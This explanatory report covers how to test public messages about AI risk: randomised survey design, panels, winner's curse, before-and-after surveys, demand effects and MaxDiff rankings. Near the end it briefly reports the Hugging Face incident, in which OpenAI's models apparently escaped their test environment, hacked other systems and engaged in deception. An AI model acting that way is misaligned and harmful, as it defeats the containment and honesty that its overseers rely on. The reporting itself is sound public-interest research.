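Putting more questions between the baseline and the message did not reduce the problem in these experiments. Asking the baseline questions in a separate survey a week earlier might, but some people will not return for the second survey. The separate survey is still worth running if the main outcome is salience, because a baseline question about AI makes the control group think about AI too.

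Researchers sometimes show every person both messages in turn, with the same question after each. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show how the effect of the first message can carry over and bias the result. Suppose an AI video raises worry by 4 points, and half of that remains when the same people go on to watch a gardening video. The difference between the groups is 4 points in the first round but only 2 in the second, because the group now watching gardening is still worried. The average of both rounds is 3, which is too low however many people take part. Researchers can test for carryover, but Liu and Zhang found that this test usually has less power than the test for the effect itself, so failing to detect carryover is only weak evidence that there is none. Showing people both versions works well for comparing two wordings of a question, but poorly for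 testing a film, because viewers still remember the film in the second round. A campaign that has already used this design can still analyse the first round alone as an ordinary experiment.

### Choosing who answers

Most message tests use an *opt-in panel*, a pool of people who signed up to answer surveys for pay. The more expensive alternative is a panel that a research organisation recruits by picking people at random. Members of the two kinds of panel differ a good deal. In the samples of Jordan and colleagues, the typical member of AmeriSpeak, a random panel, had taken 2 surveys in the past month, while the typical participant from Prolific, an opt-in panel, had taken at least 30.

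The effects differed much less. Respondents who read a message in favour of genetically modified organisms were more supportive of them than those who read a message against them, by 16 points on AmeriSpeak, 18 on Prolific and 14 on Lucid, another source of opt-in respondents. Random assignment works within any sample, so the estimate is right for the people who took part. It also holds for the country unless the message affects people outside the sample differently.

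A skewed sample could easily distort the measured effect of a message about AI risk. A reader commenting on a study by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns the public about extinction risk, cautioned that unadjusted Prolific samples are quite liberal and educated, and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The reader gave no source, but the figure can serve as an illustration. If a message added 5 points among Biden voters and 1 point among Trump voters, the sample would show an effect of 4.0 points. The effect among everyone who voted for either man in 2020, about 52% of whom chose Biden, would be 3.1 points.

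A researcher can correct this by *weighting*, which means counting each Trump voter more and each Biden voter less. Weighting makes the estimate less precise because the result then depends heavily on a few people. In this example, 1,000 weighted respondents give about as much precision as 800 unweighted ones. Many panels can recruit equal numbers from both parties, which avoids most of this loss. Neither method corrects for differences that nobody measured, such as how much someone enjoys thinking about technology.

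Some researchers now use *simulated respondents*, language models standing in for people. They describe a person to the model (say, a 45-year-old Republican nurse in Ohio), give it the message and ask how she would answer, then repeat this for thousands of other invented people. In 2024 Ashwini Ashokkumar and three co-authors found a correlation of 0.85 between the effects GPT-4 predicted and the actual effects in 70 American survey experiments. James Bisbee and colleagues reported less encouraging results the same year. ChatGPT's average answers came close to those in a large election survey, but its answers varied less than real people's and changed with small changes to the prompt.

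Both results are for models that were long out of date by late 2026, and newer ones may well be more accurate. But a high correlation across 70 very different experiments mostly shows that a model can distinguish strong treatments from weak ones. Ranking ten advertisements whose true effects differ by half a point is much harder. Simulating more people makes the standard error tiny but doesn't remove the model's errors, which all the simulated people share. A sensible use is to cut thirty drafts to ten before testing those on people. A campaign with unpublished results from earlier tests can first check whether the model predicts them.

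### Assigning people and choosing the comparison

The survey software should pick a message at random for each person separately, just before the message appears, and should save the choice even if the person quits. In 2018, Swayable instead gave everyone who arrived within the same few minutes the same video, so Hewitt and colleagues had to treat each batch as a unit when they calculated standard errors. In most of the surveys, Swayable also kept no record of people who received a video and left without answering. The software can randomise separately among Democrats and Republicans so that equal shares of both see each message. This helps in a test with 200 people but makes little difference in one with 4,000.

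Showing the control group nothing is cheap, but a three-minute video tires the treatment group and leads its least patient members to drop out. A placebo message, with the same form as the tested one but without its persuasive content, keeps fatigue and dropout similar in both groups. Swayable used public service announcements on subjects such as smoking or texting while driving as placebos.

A neutral video about AI, such as one on how companies train chatbots, is a stricter comparison. Both groups then have AI on their minds, so a difference between them comes from the argument. However, the neutral video may itself frighten or reassure people. Campaigners who already use a message can also compare the new one with it, since they often want to know whether the new one works better.

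Several messages can share one control group, but if that group happens to be unusually calm, all the messages will look effective. The control group should therefore be larger than each message group. A common rule is to make it √k times as large for k messages, or about three times as large for ten.

### Measuring again weeks later

Researchers first measure the effect right after the message, when it is largest and the danger of demand effects is probably greatest. To find out how much of it lasts, they have to ask the same people again. Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, did this about ten days later in 18 experiments with 60 comparisons between a message and a control. On average, about half of the original effect remained. The effects of new information lasted longer than those of *framing*, which changes how much weight people give to things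 they already know.

In the earlier studies that Coppock reviews, the decay of effects ranged from none to almost complete. In one, a news story in favour of regulating hog farms raised support by 24 points compared with a story against it, and the difference was just as large three weeks later. In another, a news report made people more cynical about European Union enlargement, but the effect had almost disappeared after a week. If Coppock's distinction applies to AI, a video that tells viewers about the Hugging Face break-in should have a longer-lasting effect than one that repeats a familiar warning in a darker tone.

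King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public on use* (2026) describes an experiment on attitudes to AI that also found effects lasting for days. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv paid more than 1,500 American workers to classify comments by experts online. Some workers received mostly positive comments about AI's effects on society, some received mostly negative ones, and a placebo group read about fashion trends. Four to seven days later, an apparently unrelated employer invited them to a survey on whether governments should let algorithms make decisions, such as who gets food stamps. The disguise made it hard for participants to guess which answers the researchers hoped for.

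The workers who had read positive comments, including those who had started out sceptical, were now more favourable to AI in government than the placebo group, and negative comments lowered support. An algorithm, rather than a human manager, had assigned the task to some workers. This affected their job satisfaction and performance but not their views on AI in government. So reading eight short comments changed opinions about policy more than being managed by an algorithm did. This is encouraging for anyone who writes about AI, but the subject was food stamps and police patrols, not catastrophe. The experiment also took place in early 2023, when few of the workers knew ChatGPT, and opinions have probably hardened since.

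A follow-up needs more people than the first measurement. If a 3-point effect shrinks to 1.5 points, a test with a baseline question needs four times as many people, or about 6,280 per group. If 30% do not return, the campaign has to start with almost 9,000 per group. Most campaigns should therefore follow up only their one or two best messages. They also should not treat Coppock's result as a half-life. If effects keep halving every ten days, an eighth is left after a month, but if the decay levels off, nearly half could remain. To find out which is happening, a campaign has to follow up at least twice, for example after ten days and after thirty.

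### Analysing everyone

The main analysis should include everyone assigned to a message, whether or not they watched it. Attentive viewers are likely to be more interested in AI to begin with, so comparing only them with the control group would bring back the bias that random assignment removes. Dividing the effect on everyone assigned to the message by the share who watched gives the effect on those who watched, while keeping the random comparison intact. If 75% watched and the effect on the whole group is 3 points, the effect on those who watched is 3 / 0.75 = 4 points, assuming that the video had no effect on the rest.

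People who leave before answering are a bigger problem. Suppose a video changes nobody's opinion, and half of each group of 1,000 supports a new law. If the video annoys 100 of the law's opponents into closing the survey, 500 of the remaining 900 support the law, and the campaign sees a rise of nearly 6 points. In 22 Swayable surveys whose records engineers could reconstruct, about 4% of people left after the message or placebo, and only one survey showed an effect of the message on who finished. That is reassuring, but losing 4% of each group could still shift the result by up to 4 points in either direction if the missing people's views were extreme enough. No calculation can fully correct for this, but a placebo of the same length as the message and a short questionnaire help to prevent it.

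Margalit and Raviv checked whether their findings depended on the workers who had missed the last survey. They filled in each worker's missing answers once with that worker's answers from before the task, as if the comments had had no lasting effect, and once with the answers from immediately after it, as if the effect had not faded. Their main findings held both times. Any campaign with a follow-up survey can run the same check.

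"Don't know" answers can bias the result in a similar way. In 2018, people in Swayable's placebo groups chose "no opinion" more often than those in the treatment groups, presumably because they had not just seen a video about the candidate. Excluding these answers leaves a placebo group of people who already had an opinion, and compares it with a treatment group that includes people who formed one because of the message. Reporting supporters as a share of everyone, including those with no opinion, is safer.

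Inattentive respondents dilute the effect, just as people who habitually agree do. Researchers can screen out inattentive respondents with an *attention check*, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer. Jordan and colleagues used six quality checks and excluded anyone on the opt-in panels who failed two. This removed 38 people from Prolific and 681 from Lucid, so the choice of panel matters. The check should come before the message, because the message can influence who passes a later check. However, people who pass an early check may not stay attentive, as *Survey item placement has little effect on data quality or treatment-effect estimates* (2026) points out.

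Gallegos and colleagues' study of AI labels shows how much later exclusions can matter. Their first analysis included everyone who passed the attention check, which came after the message. In it, the AI label made messages 1.0 point less persuasive than the label naming a human expert, with a range that included zero (−2.9 to +0.8). As planned, they then repeated the analysis without the people who had not believed the label, 29 in the AI group and 74 in the human group. The estimate grew to 1.8 points, just short of significance. The label may matter more to people who believe it. Or the 74 who doubted that a human had written the text may have been a different sort of reader, so that removing them left groups that differed in more than the label. There is no way to tell from the data which explanation is right, so the first analysis deserves more trust. It makes a penalty of more than 3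 points unlikely, but doesn't prove that labels have no effect.

### Comparing subgroups

If a message has a significant effect in one group but not in another, that doesn't by itself show that the groups reacted differently. Suppose the message raised support by 4 points among women and 2 among men, each with a standard error of 1.8. Only the effect among women is significant, but the difference between the two effects is 2 points with a standard error of about 2.5. These results are therefore not good evidence that the message works only on women, or even that women and men reacted differently.

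Differences in a message's effect between groups are hard to detect because each group is only part of the sample and the errors in both estimates add up. If the groups are equal halves of the sample, the standard error of the difference between their effects is twice that of the overall effect. A test with just enough people to detect a 3-point overall effect would therefore need four times as many to detect a 3-point difference between men and women, and sixteen times as many to detect a 1.5-point difference. In political advertising, such differences are also modest. Hewitt and colleagues found similar average effects for men and women, and somewhat larger effects for independents than for party supporters.

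A campaign should name one or two subgroups in its plan, such as Democrats and Republicans, and correct for the number of comparisons. Gallegos and colleagues examined five characteristics and used the *Benjamini–Hochberg* method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among reported findings. After this correction, the only significant result was that older people reacted worse to the AI label, and it only just passed. A campaign should test such a marginal result again before redesigning its messages for pensioners.

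Reporting only the largest of several effects also overstates what a message did. In the experiment with the workers, positive comments raised support by 12 points for letting AI decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction. But the researchers asked about eight kinds of decision, and the comments had little effect on support for letting AI decide on parole.

### Why the best message disappoints

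The *winner's curse* is the tendency of the best-scoring message in a test to owe part of its lead to luck. Suppose a campaign tests ten messages on 625 people each, which gives each group's level of support a standard error of 2 points, and every message actually raises support by 2 points. Scores will still vary by chance, and the highest of the ten will be on average 1.54 standard errors, or about 3 points, above the true level. The campaign will therefore report, on average, that its best message raises support by about 5 points. The overestimate grows with the number of messages tested, from about 2.3 points with five messages to about 3.7 with twenty.

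The remedy on paper is *shrinkage*, which pulls each estimate towards the average of all the messages:

shrunken effect = m + (x − m) × s² / (s² + SE²)

Here x is the message's measured effect, m is the average over all messages, SE is the standard error and s is the standard deviation of the true effects. If the messages' effects vary as much as those of the 2018 advertisements did, s is 1.4 points, the fraction is about a third, and the winning message's estimated effect shrinks from 5 points to 3.0. If they vary as much as in the lesser races of 2020, s is 0.5 points and the estimate shrinks to 2.2.

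The campaign can estimate s from its own results by subtracting SE² from the variance of the ten measured effects and taking the square root. If their standard deviation is 2.5, then s² = 6.25 − 4 = 2.25, and s is 1.5. If their standard deviation is 2 or less, the estimate of s is zero. The campaign then has no reason from the test to prefer any of the messages, and can choose the cheapest or the most accurate one. This estimate is rough with only ten messages, so it makes sense to compare it with the advertising archive, where s was about half the average effect.

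Picking the winner is still better than picking at random. With s = 1.4, the top scorer in such a test is on average 1.2 points better than a typical message. With s = 0.5, the gain is only 0.2 points, and the money might be better spent showing any decent message to more people.

To learn how effective the winning message is, the campaign has to test it again on new people. Luck from the first round does not carry over, so the second estimate is free of the winner's curse, as long as the campaign reports it whatever the result. The retest needs only the winner, a control group and perhaps the message the campaign would otherwise have used, so each group can be much larger than in the first round. If a message scores 5 points in the first test and 2 in the second, the drop does not mean that either test was flawed, and the campaign should report the 2 points to its funder.

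## What before-and-after surveys can show

Few groups that give talks or make videos about AI risk can pay for thousands of respondents. The common cheap alternative is a *before-and-after survey*, which asks the same people the same question before and after a message, with no control group. The survey compares each person with themselves, which removes the differences between people, so even 50 respondents can produce a result that looks clear.

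The weakness is that the first answer has to stand in for Y₀, the answer the person would have given at the end without the message. The change in her answer has two parts:

after − before = (Y₁ − Y₀) + (Y₀ − before)

The change in a person's answer between the two surveys is the sum of the treatment effect, which is the change caused by the message, and the change that would have happened anyway, for example because of the news or because she thought harder about the question the second time. Reporting the whole change as the effect of the message assumes that the second part is zero.

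### Articles and videos about extinction

Alexia Georgiadis used this design in a 2023 study for the Existential Risk Observatory. She ran ten online surveys with 50 American or Dutch adults each. Before and after reading an article or watching a video, participants ranked events that might cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the chance that AI would. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. On average, 40% of participants ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time, with a range of 26% to 64% across the articles and videos.

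The ranking is weak evidence of concern about AI. Someone who has just read about AI ending humanity may well name AI when asked for possible causes of extinction, whether or not it worries her.

The study also counted an individual change as an effect only if the person gave a higher probability the second time. A lower probability counted as no effect, the same as an unchanged answer. Suppose (with invented numbers) that an article has no effect, but answers vary at random, so that 30% of readers give a higher number the second time and 30% give a lower one. Under this rule, the article would seem to have raised awareness in 30% of its readers. The average rise of 6.8 points is the better figure to quote because it includes the decreases as well as the increases.

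In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more news items on 350 Americans, again with 50 people per item. The Economist's item had the largest effect on the ranking, with 52% of participants moving AI up. The figure was 48% for items from CNBC and CNN and for a Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, and about 30% for two Fox News items. The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets persuade better, since more than 80% of participants trusted the top four sources at least somewhat, compared with 55% and 62% for the Fox items.

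That is plausible, but the surveys were too small to show it. With 50 people per item, each percentage has a standard error of about 7 points. If all seven items worked equally well, the best and worst would still differ by about 19 points on average, and the actual gap was 22. The ranking of the items also depended on the measure. The Fox News video and The Economist's item each raised the average extinction estimate by about 8 points, and Yudkowsky's article raised it the most, by 11.

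The two rounds also give an idea of how far opinion can move on its own. Before reading or watching anything, 6.9% of participants in December 2022 and 12.3% in April 2023 named AI as a possible cause of extinction. (The Observatory called this growth of 178%, but it is 78%.) News coverage after ChatGPT's release may explain much of the rise, although only the first round included Dutch participants. However, news can hardly affect the comparison when participants answer the before and after questions in the same short survey.

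### Asking people whether they changed their minds

Noah Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* describes an online pilot that did not measure participants' concern beforehand. He recruited 20 friends and relatives, and 80 people through Prolific for $125.71. Each read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then said whether it had affected their concern about catastrophic risks from AI. The survey took about three minutes. In total, 79% said they were more concerned (27% slightly, 31% moderately and 21% much more), 19% reported no change and 2% were less concerned. Wilson concluded that public concern about AI risk is highly tractable.

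Everyone read a text about AI risk, so the random assignment only allows a comparison between the texts. A story about gradually losing control of AI scored highest, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.18). Wilson reports a medium effect size (Cohen's f = 0.228) and interprets it as the impact of the reading. This statistic measures how much the results differed between the four texts, so it can't show how readers compare with people who read nothing.

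The 79% figure depends on people's ability to report their own change of mind. In 2017 a pollster asked 575 Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, the Republican Senate candidate, made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% said more likely. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, argue that these voters meant that they supported him anyway. When they let people state their opinion first, people reported smaller changes.

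Graham and Coppock (2021) compared the "more or less" question with randomised experiments on the same information. The question gave the wrong direction in 12 of 20 comparisons, and the *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)* leave that count unchanged. A better version, which asks people for their current opinion and then what they would have answered without the information, gave the wrong direction in 3 of the 20. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* tested both versions on worries about COVID. When asked directly about change, 39% of people said they were more concerned, compared with 17% under the two-part version.

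Wilson's question can lead to the same mistake. Readers who were already alarmed could say so only by claiming they had become more alarmed. Three of the five answers were degrees of "more concerned", and one was "less concerned".

Asking the question twice avoids relying on people's poor memory of what they used to think. Jordan and colleagues asked people whether their view had changed since earlier in the same survey. Of those whose answer had changed, only 39% reported the change correctly, half said their view was about the same, and 11% reported a change in the opposite direction. Of those who had given the same answer twice, 19% reported a change.

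### The Harvard talk

The most informative before-and-after survey on AI risk so far is probably the one from a Harvard event in March 2026. The speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI, and coauthor with Eliezer Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed his argument for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised objections collected beforehand, and then took questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares also wrote the paper about the survey, so they were evaluating their own event.

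About 180 people came to the event. Of these, 129 answered an anonymous survey on their phones beforehand and 113 answered it afterwards. The researchers could match both responses for 89 people. The main question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies continue largely unimpeded.

The median estimate rose from 50% to 70% and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. The mean is the better summary because respondents chose from seven ranges, and a few people moving to the next range could shift the median by a whole range. Most people (54 of 89) did not change their answer, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Average confidence in the estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale.

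| Heard about the topic before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing at all.) The pattern makes sense, since an argument should move people more when it is new to them. However, respondents answered the question about familiarity only after the event. Someone impressed by the talk may have decided that she hadn't known much before, which would produce part of the pattern by itself. The row for experts also covers only ten people, who rated their own expertise. None of them moved up, but there would be about an 8% chance of that even if experts were as likely to move up as people who had heard a great deal.

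Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people chose to attend an event with a provocative title, and that many attendees did not complete both surveys. They also note that respondents may have felt social pressure to give higher estimates, that the ranges were coarse, and that one event with one speaker may not represent others. The audience was unusual. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, a tenth of this audience's median before the talk. That difference limits how far the results apply to other audiences, but it doesn't explain why these people's answers rose.

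Random variation doesn't explain the shift either. If people who changed their answers were equally likely to go up or down, the chance of 29 or more out of 35 going up would be about 1 in 17,000. The paper reports a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favour of an upward shift. But that ratio only compares a shift with no shift, so it would be just as high if all 29 people had raised their answers out of politeness.

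### Demand effects

A *demand effect* is a change in answers that comes from guessing what the researcher wants to hear. The best evidence from online surveys is reassuring. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five well-known political experiments with more than 12,000 respondents and told some of them, chosen at random, what the researchers expected to find. This did not make the treatment effects larger. They then offered a $0.25 bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, the bonus enlarged the effect by 14 percentage points in one experiment and by about 5 in another. Among respondents from the survey company Qualtrics, it made no detectable difference. On the most pessimistic reading of their data, Mummolo and Peterson estimate that demand effects inflate an ordinary result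 by two to three points.

Economists have reached similar conclusions. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) changed what participants in 11 classic tasks believed the researchers wanted. They estimated bounds on demand effects that averaged 0.13 standard deviations, and judged typical effects to be modest. A later review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that good design is usually enough to deal with the problem.

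The effects may be small partly because online respondents don't pay enough attention to help confirm the researcher's hypothesis, an objection discussed in *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019). Mummolo and Peterson's own data partly support this. Only a third of respondents could pick the hypothesis from a list when nobody had told them what it was, and many still failed after reading it minutes earlier. Respondents in most randomised experiments also see just one version of the message, so they have to work out what the researcher is comparing. The repeated question in a before-and-after survey makes the purpose much easier to guess.

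The Harvard audience had listened for an hour and knew which answer the speaker hoped for. Mummolo and Peterson note that demand effects in laboratory experiments come mainly from subtle cues in direct contact with researchers, which online surveys lack. A live event has many such cues. The poll's anonymity must have helped, but people can want to be agreeable even when nobody is checking their answers.

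Even a modest demand effect could account for much of the 6.4-point rise. If the estimates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, their standard deviation would be about 29 points, and an effect of 0.13 standard deviations would be 3.8 points, more than half of the rise. The larger shifts among newcomers could reflect either persuasion or demand effects, because people without a firm view are easier to persuade and probably also quicker to give the answer that seems wanted. People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, but a respondent who wanted to show that the talk had convinced her could raise both answers. The data therefore cannot rule out demand effects, which are the most serious objection to the result.

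### Memory, early leavers and regression to the mean

People who repeat the first answer they remember giving hide any real change in their views, so memory can't explain the rise at Harvard. If repeating answers shrank the effect by 20%, the average that Jordan and colleagues found in their experiments, the rise would otherwise have been 8 points. But the first survey may also have made people listen for an answer to its question, so that the talk affected them more. The matched answers cannot show whether this happened, because everyone in that group took the first survey.

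Sceptics may also have been more likely to leave early, which alone could raise the average if all the early answers were compared with all the late ones. Matching prevents this by comparing each of the 89 people only with themselves. But matching can't show how the event affected the 40 people who answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among all 129 who took that survey was 4.4 points instead of 6.4. The rise would disappear only if those 40 had lowered their estimates by an average of 14 points, which is hard to believe when only 6 of the other 89 lowered theirs at all. The effect on the 51 or so people who skipped the first survey is unknown.

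*Regression to the mean* is the tendency of people with an unusually high or low first answer to give a more ordinary one the next time, because part of what made the first answer unusual was chance. If the spread of answers is the same both times and the correlation between them is r, a group that starts D points below the average will rise by about

(1 − r) × D

without any message. This can badly mislead a campaign that reports results only for sceptics. If they start 30 points below the average and r is 0.8, their estimates will rise by 6 points even if the film does nothing, which is nearly the whole rise at Harvard. But Kestin and Soares did not select people for their low first answers. In an unselected group, low answers rise and high ones fall, and the average stays about the same. The first answers also did not significantly predict who moved, although under regression to the mean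 the low ones should have tended to go up and the high ones down. This explanation can be set aside for the Harvard result.

So the talk very probably raised these people's answers that evening by several points. We don't know how much of the rise was a change of belief, or whether any of it lasted until the weekend.

### Cheap repairs

The most useful repair is a *delayed group*, which gets the same message later. Suppose 200 people sign up for a talk. The organisers ask everyone the main question at registration, invite a random half to the talk in March and the other half to a repeat in April, and survey everyone again between the two dates. The estimated effect is

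(after − before in the March group) − (after − before in the April group)

which removes news, repeated questions and regression to the mean, since they affect both groups alike. Nobody has to miss the talk, and the main extra cost is a second evening. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 29 points and the two answers have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error is about 2.6 points. The test would then have about a 70% chance of detecting an effect as large as the rise at Harvard, provided that everyone attends and answers. As in any randomised test, people who were invited in March but stayed at home still count in the March group.

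A delayed group is even easier to arrange online, because half the participants can answer the second set of questions before watching the video instead of after.

When organisers can't split the audience, they can use a *placebo talk*, asking the same questions about AI before and after a talk on, say, black holes in the same series. If that audience's estimates also rise by 3 points, being asked twice probably accounts for about 3 of the points at the AI talk too. The two audiences chose different evenings, so this comparison is weaker than random assignment. The Observatory could have made the stronger comparison for its news items by randomly assigning an eighth group of 50 to read about something unrelated, which would have added only a seventh to the number of participants in April 2023.

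Neither repair removes demand effects, because only people who heard the AI talk know what its speaker hopes for. Researchers can gauge these effects by adapting the method of de Quidt and colleagues. In the final survey, they tell some of the audience, chosen at random, that the organisers expect estimates to go up, and tell the rest that the organisers expect them to go down. If the two groups' answers barely differ, the audience is probably not trying hard to please. If they differ by 6 points, a 6-point rise between the first and final surveys is poor evidence of persuasion.

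A follow-up survey a few weeks later also helps, particularly if someone other than the speaker sends the invitation, because the wish to please the speaker should have faded by then. The delayed group has to take the follow-up too, before hearing the repeat talk, or the organisers may mistake the effect of a month of AI news for a lasting effect of the talk. To match answers without collecting names, they can ask people to make up a code they can work out again later, such as the last two digits of their phone number and the first three letters of the street where they grew up.

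## Ratings, forced choices and focus groups

A campaign that has drafted eighteen messages can rarely afford to test them all in a randomised trial. Detecting a 3-point effect of each message would take about 35,000 respondents, with a baseline question and a shared control group. This would cost about $87,000 at the $2.50 per respondent that Hewitt and colleagues assume. Asking 1,000 people which of the eighteen messages they find most convincing would cost a few thousand dollars.

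The cheaper survey, though, measures what people think of a message rather than how it affects them. Someone may admire a film that doesn't change her opinion, or dislike one that still worries her a week later. People who rate a message highly often agree with its conclusion, but as *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* points out, making a message better liked does not necessarily change more minds.

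The simplest way to rate a message is to ask people whether they agree with it. To learn which messages about AI voters find most compelling, the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank, asked them whether they agreed with statements from well-known people with strong opinions on AI (*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). One of the two most popular statements was that AI is helping to install "a rich and powerful elite". Only 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that AI may be the best thing civilisation has ever created, and 31% disagreed. But agreement mostly shows what people thought before they read the message. A voter who already distrusted technology companies, for example, could agree with the statement about elites without being influenced by it.

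### How MaxDiff works

When people rate messages one at a time, many give nearly everything a four out of five. MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling) avoids this by making them choose. The survey shows a respondent a few messages, typically four or five, and asks which is the best and which is the worst. Then it shows her another few, and so on, until she has seen each message several times. Because the software picks each set at random, every message competes with many others. A message's score is

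score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) / times shown

so it runs from −1, if everyone always picks the message as the worst, to +1, if everyone always picks it as the best. Here is an invented example with just four messages, all of which appear on each of 200 screens.

| Message about | Shown | Best | Worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs | 200 | 80 | 30 | +0.25 |
| Harm to children | 200 | 60 | 30 | +0.15 |
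| Inequality | 200 | 15 | 40 | −0.125 |
| Extinction | 200 | 45 | 100 | −0.275 |

The four scores always add up to zero because each screen produces one best and one worst. A message scores zero when people pick it as the best and as the worst equally often, given the other messages on the list, so a message with that score may still have an effect. If the campaign replaced its two strongest messages with weak ones, the scores of the other two would rise even though their wording hadn't changed.

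The score also hides disagreement. In the example, extinction comes last, yet people picked it as best three times as often as they picked inequality. A campaign that wants a law to sound reasonable to most voters should probably avoid a message that half the audience likes least. One that needs a few thousand committed volunteers might do better with the extinction message, because it cares about the 45 best picks, not the 100 worst picks. Published MaxDiff scores should therefore include separate counts of best and worst picks.

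### Jobs first, extinction last

The best-known MaxDiff test of messages about AI risk is in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. The Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI, ran it with the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans from five online panels and weighted the results by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent completed 15 rounds of four randomly chosen messages.

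Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst, and existential risk had the lowest score. The paper concludes that extinction is not an effective theme for engaging the public, and suggests this is because people avoid reminders of death and struggle to relate to unprecedented dangers.

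The test precisely measures which messages people prefer. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the standard error of its score is about 0.01 to 0.02, depending on how consistent each person's choices were. The researchers also kept the messages similar in length, which removes one common reason for preferring one text to another.

The comparison between themes is much less reliable because it rests on three messages per theme. People strongly disliked one of the mental health messages, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," and it lowered the whole theme's average. Without it, mental health scores zero, the middle of the scale, so the theme's low score comes from a single message. Another writer's three messages on extinction might also have scored quite differently. If, for illustration, the scores of messages on the same theme had a standard deviation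 of 0.2, the average of three would have a standard error of about 0.12 as a measure of the theme. Reducing that error would require more messages per theme, not more respondents.

The paper's abstract also overstates how uniform the result was. It calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but according to the results section the theme ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24 and last or second-last in most other groups.

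The test had no control group, so it cannot show whether any of the messages changed anyone's opinion, or in which direction. If all 18 had made people slightly less willing to support regulation, the jobs messages could still have come first. They may even have scored well because many people already agreed with them, which would have left fewer minds to change. In the Seismic Foundation's earlier survey of five countries, 57% of people were already concerned about AI's effect on jobs, and people easily find a message compelling when it repeats what they already believe.

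Most seriously, the paper treats a preference between messages as readiness to act. It says that respondents chose the most and least compelling messages, and that the survey was meant to find out which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. From these choices it concludes that jobs and children have the highest potential to mobilise people, but the survey didn't measure whether anyone acted. The paper's own focus groups give reason to doubt the conclusion, at least for jobs, the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Readers could therefore find a message about jobs the most compelling on the list and respond by retraining rather than taking political action.

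Other people who cite the result tend to leave out this caution. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a proposal for a new organisation to advise on AI safety communication, says that messages about jobs and children "mobilised best" and that existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Someone who reads only the proposal would think the researchers had observed people mobilising.

A ranking also depends on what is on the list. When Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes psychological research, had people rate 16 concerns about AI, the top three were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. None of these was among the six themes in the MaxDiff test, so jobs may have come first partly because the test left out concerns that would have ranked higher.

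Rankings also change over time. After an Anthropic researcher's widely shared resignation in September 2026, the salience of AI rose as much in a week as in the whole previous year, according to the pollster David Shor, whom Zvi cites in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, but a message about AI escaping human control probably reads differently to people who have seen news reports of it than it did to people in October 2025.

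The ranking may still be right. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that extinction also came last in a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026, which is better evidence than forced choices, however many there are. Given the MaxDiff result, it is reasonable to test messages about jobs and children first, but not to drop extinction messages without testing them.

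### Dial tests before and after the Hugging Face incident

In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show their reactions to a speech or script as they hear it. The researcher gets a graph of these ratings over time and can ask the group why ratings fell when the speaker mentioned regulation, for example. A survey about the whole script would give only an overall score, not the reasons for it.

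*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the American research firm Engagious, describes two rounds of such sessions. The firm held them on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It expected that a script would need to start with problems people already worried about, use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks, and then turn to regulation.

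The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to make catastrophe believable. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Engagious does not report the conservatives' reasons in detail, but it does say that the future dangers had come across in the first round as conjecture and implausible fearmongering. This suggests that the speakers' authority was not enough without an event to point to. Conservatives may also have distrusted these men or wondered why they kept building something so dangerous, but this is a guess.

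Between the two rounds, more details of the Hugging Face incident became public. Engagious took out the executives and put in a simple account of how OpenAI's models had escaped their test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. The revised script ran as follows:

1. Current problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
2. An emerging problem: the Hugging Face incident.
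3. Future problems: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and AI threatening humanity by itself.
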